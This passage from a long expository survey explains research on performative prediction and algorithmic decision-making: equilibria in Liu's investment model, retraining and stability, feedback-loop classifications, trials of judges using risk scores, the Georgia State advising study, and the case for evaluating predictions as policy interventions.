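*Realizability* means that some rule could judge everyone's qualification from observable features without error. If it holds, the only equilibrium in which anyone invests is the best one, with 60% of each group qualifying in the example. For a single group, Liu and her co-authors proved that a nearly perfect rule gives nearly the same result, as long as the group doesn't start with almost everyone or almost no one qualified. They noted that an institution can check for such a rule in its data. Static evaluation, which scores a rule on a fixed dataset, can therefore give some assurance about the long run, but only if the score is nearly perfect.

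Without realizability, even a single group can have several equilibria. Suppose a test has three possible results, with invented numbers for illustration. Qualified people get a high mark 30% of the time and a middling one 70% of the time. Unqualified people get a middling mark 30% of the time and a low one 70% of the time. An employer gains 1 unit from hiring a qualified person and loses 1 unit from hiring an unqualified person, so it hires people with middling marks only if more than 30% of the group is qualified.

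Under the generous rule, the employer accepts every qualified person and 30% of the unqualified. The gap in acceptance rates is 70 points, and 42% of the group qualifies, which is enough to justify the generous rule. If the employer hires only people with high marks, the gap is 30 points and 18% qualifies, which justifies the strict rule. The same group, with the same abilities, could end up in either position.

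### Separate rules and subsidies

Liu and her co-authors compared two remedies. The first, which they call decoupling, uses a separate rule for each group. If a perfect rule exists within each group, decoupling never lowers any group's qualification rate and usually raises at least one. In the example with cut-offs of 40 and 80, the university would apply each cut-off to its own group, and 60% of each group would qualify.

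If no such rule exists, separate rules can keep a group's qualification rate low. Suppose the employer with the three-mark test has applicants from the north, 42% of them qualified, and from the south, 18% qualified. With separate rules, the employer stays strict with southerners and their rate stays at 18%. If northerners make up 60% of applicants, 32.4% of the whole pool is qualified, so a joint rule would accept middling marks from everyone and the southern rate would rise to 42%. But if northerners were only 40% of the pool, the joint rule would be strict and the northern rate would fall to 18%. Whether to separate the rules therefore depends on the groups' starting rates and relative sizes.

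The second remedy is to subsidise the cost of qualifying. A $1,300 grant to each southerner who qualifies would raise the group's qualification rate from 18% to 31% even under the strict rule. The employer would then start accepting middling marks, and 55% would qualify. If the grant later ended, the rate would fall only to 42%. Liu and her co-authors proved that lowering a group's costs creates a better equilibrium for that group, whether or not realizability holds. However, the cycle may not reach that equilibrium, and other groups may lose. Liu warned that subsidising test preparation instead, which raises scores without making anyone more qualified, could harm disadvantaged groups.

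Coate and Loury had examined a third remedy, requiring employers to promote the same share of each group. This sometimes eliminates the stereotype, but employers who still doubt a group may comply by lowering the standard for its members. Those workers then expect to be promoted without qualifying, so fewer of them invest in becoming qualified. Coate and Loury thought that rewarding workers directly for advancement would be more reliable, an argument close to Liu's case for subsidies.

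Liu and her co-authors also ran simulations with the 2003 credit scores from the lending paper. People first decide whether to acquire the means to repay a loan, for example by working at a stable job, and they always repay if they have the means and default if they don't. When the costs of acquiring the means were spread evenly over a range, using a separate rule for each group raised the qualification rates of white and Asian people and lowered those of Black and Hispanic people, all by less than three percentage points. When the costs were clustered around two values, the effects could be large and depended on the starting qualification rates.

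Lowering the average cost for the Black group generally raised its rate. But large subsidies reduced other groups' rates, and cutting the average cost from 0.6 to below 0.35 of the model's maximum lowered the Black group's own final rate. With separate rules and an average cost of 0.30, its rate cycled and never settled. The score distributions were real, but the decisions to invest and their costs were assumed. The paper warns against reading the results as policy advice and says a real test would need randomised trials.

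### What retraining can and cannot find

Retraining means using a model and then fitting it again to the data that result. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, founded the theory that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey. It calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, and *performatively optimal* if no other model does better when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. Liu's equilibria are stable in this sense, but they need not be optimal, even for the institution.

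The employer in the three-mark example earns 5.4 units a year from every 100 southern applicants under the strict rule. If it accepted middling marks, it would lose 6.6 units in the first year, and then earn 24.6 a year once 42% of southerners were qualified. Retraining would never lead it to accept those marks, because each year's data show again that only 18% are qualified. In their *Performative Prediction* survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. They distinguish learning, which means fitting the population as it is, from steering, which means changing the population to suit the institution better. Steering would also help the applicants in this example, but their interests don't always match the institution's.

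An auditor with fresh data would find the employer's belief about southerners accurate, which is a serious problem for static evaluation. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves an extreme version of this problem, in which predictions can match the outcomes they cause even though they come from the model with the worst possible performative risk, meaning its average error on the data it produces.

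Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining settles at a single stable point under two conditions. The data must shift only a little when the model changes, and the error measure must be well behaved, so that a small shift in the data changes the best model only slightly. The university in Liu's model doesn't meet the second condition. Its applicants' qualification rates change smoothly with the cut-off, but a tiny change in those rates can make its best cut-off jump from 57 to 40 or 80. The theory also explains little about why people respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the theory assumes smooth responses, while other models, like Liu's, start from what people want.

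Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that retraining can settle even when a model has a strong influence. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. If $f^*$ is the video's quality and $f_t$ is the current prediction, the next prediction is

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of quality's effect, $\beta$ is the strength of the prediction's own effect, and $\delta$ is a penalty on large predictions. Say quality alone is worth 10 minutes and each predicted minute adds two more. Starting from zero and with no penalty, the predictions run 10, 30, 70 and upwards without limit. With $\delta = 2$, they go 3.3, 5.6, 7.0 and settle at 10.

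Hardt's result requires that part of the outcome be independent of the model and that people respond to predictions in a regular way. It doesn't cover Liu's university example, where the best rule changes abruptly. Even when retraining leads to a stable model, that model may be at one of Liu's bad equilibria.

### Kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops in them by what the decision changes.

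| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | A person's real qualities | Students study harder to meet a college's admission rule |
| Feature | What the institution measures | A borrower's credit score rises after she repays |
| Outcome | The result being predicted | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
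| Model | The data for retraining | A lender learns nothing about applicants it rejected |

The 2018 lending model contains a feature loop, and the investment model contains an individual loop. Pagan and colleagues call a loop "adversarial" when people act strategically to get a better decision, even if they do it by studying honestly. In their simulations of a recommender system, a sampling loop shrank one group from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users, but a feature loop eventually corrected an initial underestimate of one group's interests.

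Pagan and colleagues also describe a confusion in terminology that affects Liu's blog post. Liu calls her loops "negative" because they do harm, but in control theory a positive loop amplifies a change and a negative loop dampens it. The admissions example is therefore a positive loop with a bad result. The institution that keeps switching between two groups is closer to negative feedback, since it always moves towards the group that is behind, but it overshoots each time. Pagan and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a system settles, and whether it settles somewhere desirable.

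### Competition for limited places

The university in Liu's model accepts everyone it judges qualified. Real universities have a limited number of places, so an applicant's chances also depend on how hard everyone else works. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, modelled a school that admits people by their rank after they have made an effort. They found that in equilibrium everyone works to keep their rank, so the order and each applicant's chances are the same as if nobody had made an effort.

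A disadvantaged environment does change how applicants rank. Suppose skill is spread evenly in two groups of equal size, but members of one get scores 20% lower for the same skill and effort. If the school admits the top 20% of applicants, it admits 28.9% of the advantaged group and 11.1% of the other. If it instead holds a lottery that gives everyone in the top half a 40% chance, it admits 22.2% and 17.8%. The lottery also makes a high rank less valuable, so applicants spend less effort keeping it. Among the highly skilled, this narrows the gap in welfare between the groups.

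A lottery usually lowers the scores of the students a school admits, though Liu and colleagues found cases in which a lottery with three levels of admission chances serves the school better than taking the top scorers. The benefit to applicants also assumes that effort is worth nothing to them except as a way of getting in. In the investment model, less effort counts as harm because it means fewer qualified people. Whether a lottery helps applicants depends on whether they are cramming for a test or learning something useful.

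Competition also affects learning in matching markets, which Liu studied in her thesis and in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (2019), written with Horia Mania and Michael I. Jordan. A freelancer who tries a client she is unsure about may displace another freelancer who already knows that he works well with that client. The abstract of Liu's thesis, *Social Dynamics of Machine Learning for Decision Making*, describes algorithms for a central platform and others that let participants use past data to avoid competing when there is no such platform. Liu also studied whether participants would gain by ignoring the algorithm's advice, and found several cases in which following it was in their interest.

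### Do people and institutions behave this way?

In Liu's investment model, people know their costs and infer their chances from how the institution has treated their group. People who overestimate discrimination would invest too little even under a fair rule. Liu and her co-authors acknowledge that people may be unable to choose their outcome, since a capable business owner can default because of an economic shock. They also assume that the institution knows its error rates for everyone, although an employer normally sees outcomes only for the people it hires.

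The response is probably also slow. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) describes a labour market in which new workers choose their training under the current hiring policy while older workers gradually retire. An employer that retrains its hiring model every year would see only part of the response to each rule. The employer in that paper plans for the long-run workforce, while the employer in Liu's work considers only the current workforce.

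*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports field evidence that people adapt to algorithms. In a large experiment in Kenya, decision rules designed to allow for people changing their behaviour outperformed standard ones. But the participants were altering the behaviour that a rule measures, which is much quicker and cheaper than getting an education.

Evidence on the investment mechanism is less favourable. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020) cites Neal and Johnson, who argue that Black Americans have stronger incentives than white Americans to acquire skills. Standard models of this kind predict the opposite. If Neal and Johnson are right, weak incentives can't explain the racial wage gap. Higher costs of acquiring skills still might, and subsidies would address those costs directly.

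Institutions may also want something other than qualified people. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, argue that researchers watch for applicants gaming a test but often assume that the test serves society's goals. They imagine a law firm that values knowledge of golf because it tends to indicate a privileged background. A capable graduate from a poorer family who takes golf lessons is gaming the firm's test, but she is also getting past an unfair barrier. In Liu's model she would be meeting the cost of qualifying, and a subsidy for golf lessons would count as a success because more people would qualify, whether or not the qualification was worth having.

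## Why an accurate prediction may not improve the outcome

Even if nobody changes their behaviour because of a model, its predictions help people only if someone acts on them and the action works. A college may know exactly which first-year students will drop out, but not whether to offer them tutoring, money or something else. For a 2023 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Liu and three co-authors consulted education researchers about machine learning and found a significant gap between predicting how students will do and helping them. "You don't improve things by predicting them better," one of the researchers told them. Liu, Barocas and colleagues quoted the remark later that year in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, which models the problem mathematically.

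### Knowing who will fail and knowing what would help

In the model, each person has hidden *states*, such as whether a student has enough time to study or knows enough calculus, and these determine the outcome. A planner, such as a college official, can't see the states directly. She can take a limited number of measurements, such as a diagnostic test or an income survey, and then pay for one action that changes one state. A measurement has a high *prediction value* if it lets her forecast the outcome with few errors. Its *action value* is what she gains from the best actions she can choose once she knows the result:

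$$\text{action value of } M = \mathbb{E}\left[u(Y_1) - u(Y_0) - k\right]$$

Here $M$ is the measurement, $Y_0$ is the outcome if she does nothing, and $Y_1$ is the outcome if she takes the best action given the result of $M$. The cost of that action is $k$, and $u$ is the value she places on an outcome.

The paper's simplest example has two states, and the numbers here are made up to fit it. Of 160 students, 90 have both the time and the preparation they need and will pass. The other 70 will fail because 30 lack only time, 30 lack only preparation, and 10 lack both. Financial aid gives a student time and tutoring gives preparation, but the college can offer each student only one. Each offer costs 0.3 of what a pass is worth to the college.

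A perfect forecast identifies the 70 students who will fail, but doesn't show what each of them lacks. The college can do no better than give all 70 the same help, and 30 of them then pass. A survey showing only who lacks time is a worse forecast, because it misses the students who lack only preparation. But it lets the college offer aid to 40 students instead of 70, and 30 of them still pass. The best of the three is a *pivotal* measurement, as the paper calls it, which here identifies the 30 students who need only tutoring to pass.

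| What the college learns about each student | Wrong forecasts | Offers of help | Extra passes | Net gain, in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she will pass | 0 | 70 | 30 | 9 |
| Whether she lacks time | 30 | 40 | 30 | 18 |
| Whether tutoring alone would be enough | 40 | 30 | 30 | 21 |

If each offer cost half as much as a pass is worth, the perfect forecast would be of no use to the college, while the other two measurements would still bring net gains of 10 and 15. The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease is something like a pivotal measurement for doctors because it indicates a particular treatment, whereas a cough could have many causes.

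Liu and colleagues proved that predicting the outcome has the highest possible action value only if a single action would work for everyone who would otherwise fail. Even when the planner takes other measurements as well, it could usually do better by replacing the forecast with a different measurement. An exception is when the other measurements narrow the group down to people who all need the same thing. If no student in the example lacked both time and preparation, the college could use the forecast and the pivotal measurement together to determine whom to tutor and whom to give money.

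Because the theorem applies even to perfect forecasts, better accuracy can't solve the problem. But the theorem compares the forecast with every logically possible measurement, including ones that no college could make. It also assumes that the planner knows how the states produce the outcome, and colleges often don't know this. So there is almost always something more useful to know than who will fail, but a college may have no way to find it.

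### Judges who change during a trial

Researchers can run a trial to find out whether predictions help. They might show a judge an algorithm's risk score in randomly chosen cases and compare her decisions with those in the other cases. This comparison relies on the assumption that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect her decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this assumption is doubtful, because a judge's experience with the algorithm changes how she treats its later scores.

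They call the probability that a judge follows the algorithm's recommendation when it differs from her own choice her *responsiveness*. They give three models of how it might change:

- **Exposure:** The more often she sees the algorithm's recommendations, the more likely she is to follow them.
- **Capacity:** The more high-risk scores she sees, the less likely she is to follow them, because she can act on only so many.
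- **Low trust:** The more mistakes she sees the algorithm make, the less likely she is to follow it. This requires her to learn how earlier cases turned out.

In the simplest exposure model, a judge's responsiveness is $b + a s$, where $s$ is the share of her past cases in which she saw a score. Her starting responsiveness is $b$, and $a$ is how strongly exposure raises it. Counting detention as 1 and release as 0, $\rho$ is the average of the recommended decision minus the judge's own. If $\rho = 0.3$, the algorithm recommends detention 30 percentage points more often than she would choose it.

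Suppose two identical judges have $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.4$. If the researchers randomise cases, each judge sees a score in half her cases and her responsiveness settles at 0.7. The scores then appear to raise the detention rate by 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. If the researchers randomise judges instead, one judge sees a score in every case and the other never does. The first judge's responsiveness settles at 0.9, and the measured effect is 27 points. The gap is $a\rho/2$, or 6 points here. A court that planned to show every judge a score in every case would need the 27-point estimate.

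Under the capacity model the gap has the opposite sign and equals $-a\rho\gamma/2$, where $\gamma$ is the share of cases that the algorithm rates as high risk. If that share is half, randomising cases gives an effect of 12 points and randomising judges gives 9. Researchers therefore can't correct a trial's result without knowing which model fits their judges. Raji and Liu note that the evidence on capacity is mixed, and that overloaded people sometimes rely on an algorithm more. Randomising judges is also difficult, because real judges differ and a fair comparison needs many of them.

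Raji and Liu tested their models on data from a real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Only one judge took part, who saw a score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu simulated two or three judges who divided these cases among themselves and responded as the models assume. Changing who saw the scores changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The defendants and outcomes were real, but the judges' changing responsiveness was assumed, so the simulations can only show how large the error could be. The researchers who ran the trial had tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no significant evidence that they did. Raji and Liu reply that the test varied only the order of the cases and kept the judge's overall exposure the same, so it couldn't have detected the effect they describe.

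In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reported that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed had dealt with changes in people's behaviour. They credit Raji and Liu with describing the problem but say that they offered no design to remove the bias. Their own proposal separates four effects:

- The *immediate* effect is what happens the first time someone gets the algorithm's help.
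- The *habituation* effect is how the result changes once they are used to it.
- The *global* effect is the sum of these two, and is what most trials are trying to measure.
- The *skilling* effect is how people who have relied on the algorithm perform when they lose it, compared with people who never had it.

For example, an alert might save five more patients in every hundred at first, then lose seven in every hundred later as doctors grew tired of it. Its global effect would be a loss of two in every hundred, but a hospital that knew all three numbers might fix the alert instead of scrapping it. To measure the four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some decision-makers to have the algorithm throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop using it at different times. In their simulations, the lower bias comes with a less precise estimate from the same number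 of people.

### What the advisers added at Georgia State

The trial behind *Discretion in the Loop* provides a rare record of what people did with an algorithm's warnings. Georgia State University randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 to either ordinary advising or the MAAPS programme. MAAPS combined software that flagged at-risk students, regular reviews of degree plans, and prompt help from specially trained advisers. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the students in the programme. After six years, these students had a graduation rate 7 percentage points higher than the control group's.

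The trial tested the whole package, and its advisers each had about 150 students, compared with about 300 elsewhere at the university. So the 7 points can't be credited to either the software or the advisers' judgement alone. To look for the advisers' contribution, the researchers examined whether they used information that the algorithm lacked. One adviser, for instance, learned that a student couldn't walk far because of a health condition and planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

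The researchers paired students who had nearly identical records at enrollment, then randomly swapped the advisers' interventions within pairs. They checked whether the real interventions were more closely linked to students' later results than the shuffled ones. If so, the advisers were probably acting on information missing from the records, changing the results, or both. Of 20 kinds of intervention, five passed the test. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the data, so the researchers estimated that about two in three interventions were plausibly well targeted.

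Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an intervention to be well targeted. The authors prove that no test on this kind of data could be sufficient, because a helpful intervention and a useless one can produce identical data. Three of the five kinds of intervention, such as warning a student about her progress towards a degree, were associated with worse results. The authors think this is because advisers sought out struggling students, and the advisers' notes support this explanation. A fourth, recommending a timetable, was associated with students returning the next term, but students who ask for a timetable probably already plan to return. None of the tests for a link between first-year advising and results after four years was statistically significant.

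The university's past risk scores were also unavailable, so the authors compared the advisers with a hypothetical algorithm that used only data recorded by enrolment. This probably makes the advisers look better informed than they were. An adviser who noticed a student's poor grades that term would count as using information the algorithm lacked, even if the real software had those grades. Of the 166 reasons in the notes for telling students to make an appointment, 109 were low engagement, usually a missed or unbooked meeting, which software could easily record. The study makes it likely that advisers' judgement mattered, but it doesn't measure how much, so it can't confirm the claim in Liu's 2024 interview that human effort matters as much as the tool.

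Eleven institutions took part in the wider trial, and only Georgia State showed significant gains. Several of the others struggled to keep their advisers or to give each student a main adviser from a central office, which fits the view that the human part of the programme matters. However, one significant gain among eleven institutions is weaker evidence for the programme than the same result from a single trial.

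### Treating a prediction as a change of policy

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) turns these concerns into a research programme. The paper grew out of a five-day workshop in Banff and has more than 30 authors from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences. It covers *automated decision systems*, which are predictive models that institutions use to inform or make decisions about people. The paper argues that an institution changes its policy when it adopts such a system, and that researchers should study the change as they would any other policy.

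They contrast Georgia State with two disappointing cases. The first is Wisconsin, where state schools used an early-warning system for dropouts. A 2023 study compared students just above and just below the risk cut-off and found weak or no effects on students. The researchers had no adequate records of what schools did after a warning, so they couldn't tell whether schools ignored the warnings or responded with help that didn't work. Schools that ignored the warnings would need to change how staff use the system, while schools whose help didn't work would need to offer better help.

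The other case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Its developer reported a score above 0.80 on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, outside researchers found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. This is weaker support for the programme than the Wisconsin case, because the model's predictions were themselves poor and a static evaluation on new patients' records was enough to reveal it. The case is evidence of the need for better tests of accuracy at least as much as for tests of outcomes.

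The programme would change three stages of the work. In design, an institution should decide whether to help the people at greatest risk or the people whom help would benefit most. If $Y$ is a bad outcome, such as becoming homeless, $Y(0)$ is what happens without help and $Y(1)$ is what happens with it, the two rules for helping someone with features $X$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] > t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X] > t$$

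where $t$ is a cut-off. Suppose help would lower one person's chance of homelessness from 80% to 75% and another's from 40% to 10%. The first rule puts the first person ahead and the second rule puts the second person ahead. Most systems follow the first rule. A 2003 study of compulsory services for unemployed Americans, which Liu and colleagues discuss, found that how long people were likely to stay on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped them. But the first rule protects the worst-off, and it is much easier to apply because nobody has to estimate the effect of the help. Liu and colleagues don't call either rule correct. They want institutions to choose one openly.

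The programme would evaluate separately whether a prediction changes decisions and whether those decisions change outcomes. In 2011, Kentucky told judges to release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without cash bail unless they gave a reason not to. According to a 2019 study by Alex Albright, Black and white defendants had received such release at similar rates before the change, but the rate then rose more for white defendants. Even after adjusting for differences between judges, the increase was 25% smaller for Black defendants. Testing the score's accuracy would not have revealed how judges would use their discretion. The case also shows that human judgement can do harm, which readers of the Georgia State results might overlook.

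In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026), the programme's newest statement on deployment, Raji, Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should work out in advance who sees a prediction, what that person can do about it, how much time they have and what the law allows. Forecasting whether a patient will return to hospital is mathematically almost the same task as forecasting whether a released prisoner will reoffend, but a hospital and a court will use the forecasts very differently. Raji and colleagues also argue that a prediction can affect outcomes only by influencing decisions. This may not hold if people learn their own scores, which students at Georgia State couldn't see. A student who hears that she is predicted to drop out may lose heart.

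The 2025 paper states that its framework applies to predictions from any method, including generative AI. It concentrates on institutions whose staff have power over the people they make decisions about, and leaves out online platforms and social media. The framework plausibly extends to a language model that produces a risk score. It is harder to apply when the model writes a page of advice, because there is no single recommendation for a caseworker to follow or reject, and she may accept only part of the advice. Wang and Baiocchi exclude many such systems from their own methods for similar reasons.

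### The cost of trials and the case for prediction

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that trials of outcomes are expensive and can be ethically difficult. Such trials are also slow. Georgia State needed six years to measure its effect on graduation, and a university could replace its software several times in that period. Cheaper methods also have limits. Comparing results before and after a system is introduced can confuse its effect with that of other reforms, and comparing people on either side of a cut-off shows the effect only for people near it.

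Waiting for a better prediction can also mean that help comes too late. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, model a planner who learns more about people over time, while those at greatest risk drop out before she can help them. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of dropping out each term for eight terms, and help would stop her from ever doing so. Help at the start prevents a dropout with probability 0.83. If the college waits four terms, the probability falls to 0.24, mainly because she will probably have left already. Shirali and colleagues find that waiting is harder to justify when people's risks differ widely or the budget is large. They study the timing of help rather than of trials, but a college that withheld promising help until a trial ended could lose students in the same way.

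Prediction may be enough when the right action is already known. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a good forecast, because she knows what umbrellas do and taking one doesn't change the weather. Liu and colleagues borrow this example from a 2015 paper by Kleinberg and others, and give a real case that may come close. Researchers in Los Angeles County predicted who was likely to become homeless so that the county could offer those people cash. If the cash keeps nearly all of them housed, whatever their circumstances, the main remaining problem is finding them. Someone must first establish that the cash works, but the county wouldn't need a new outcome trial each time the forecast improved.
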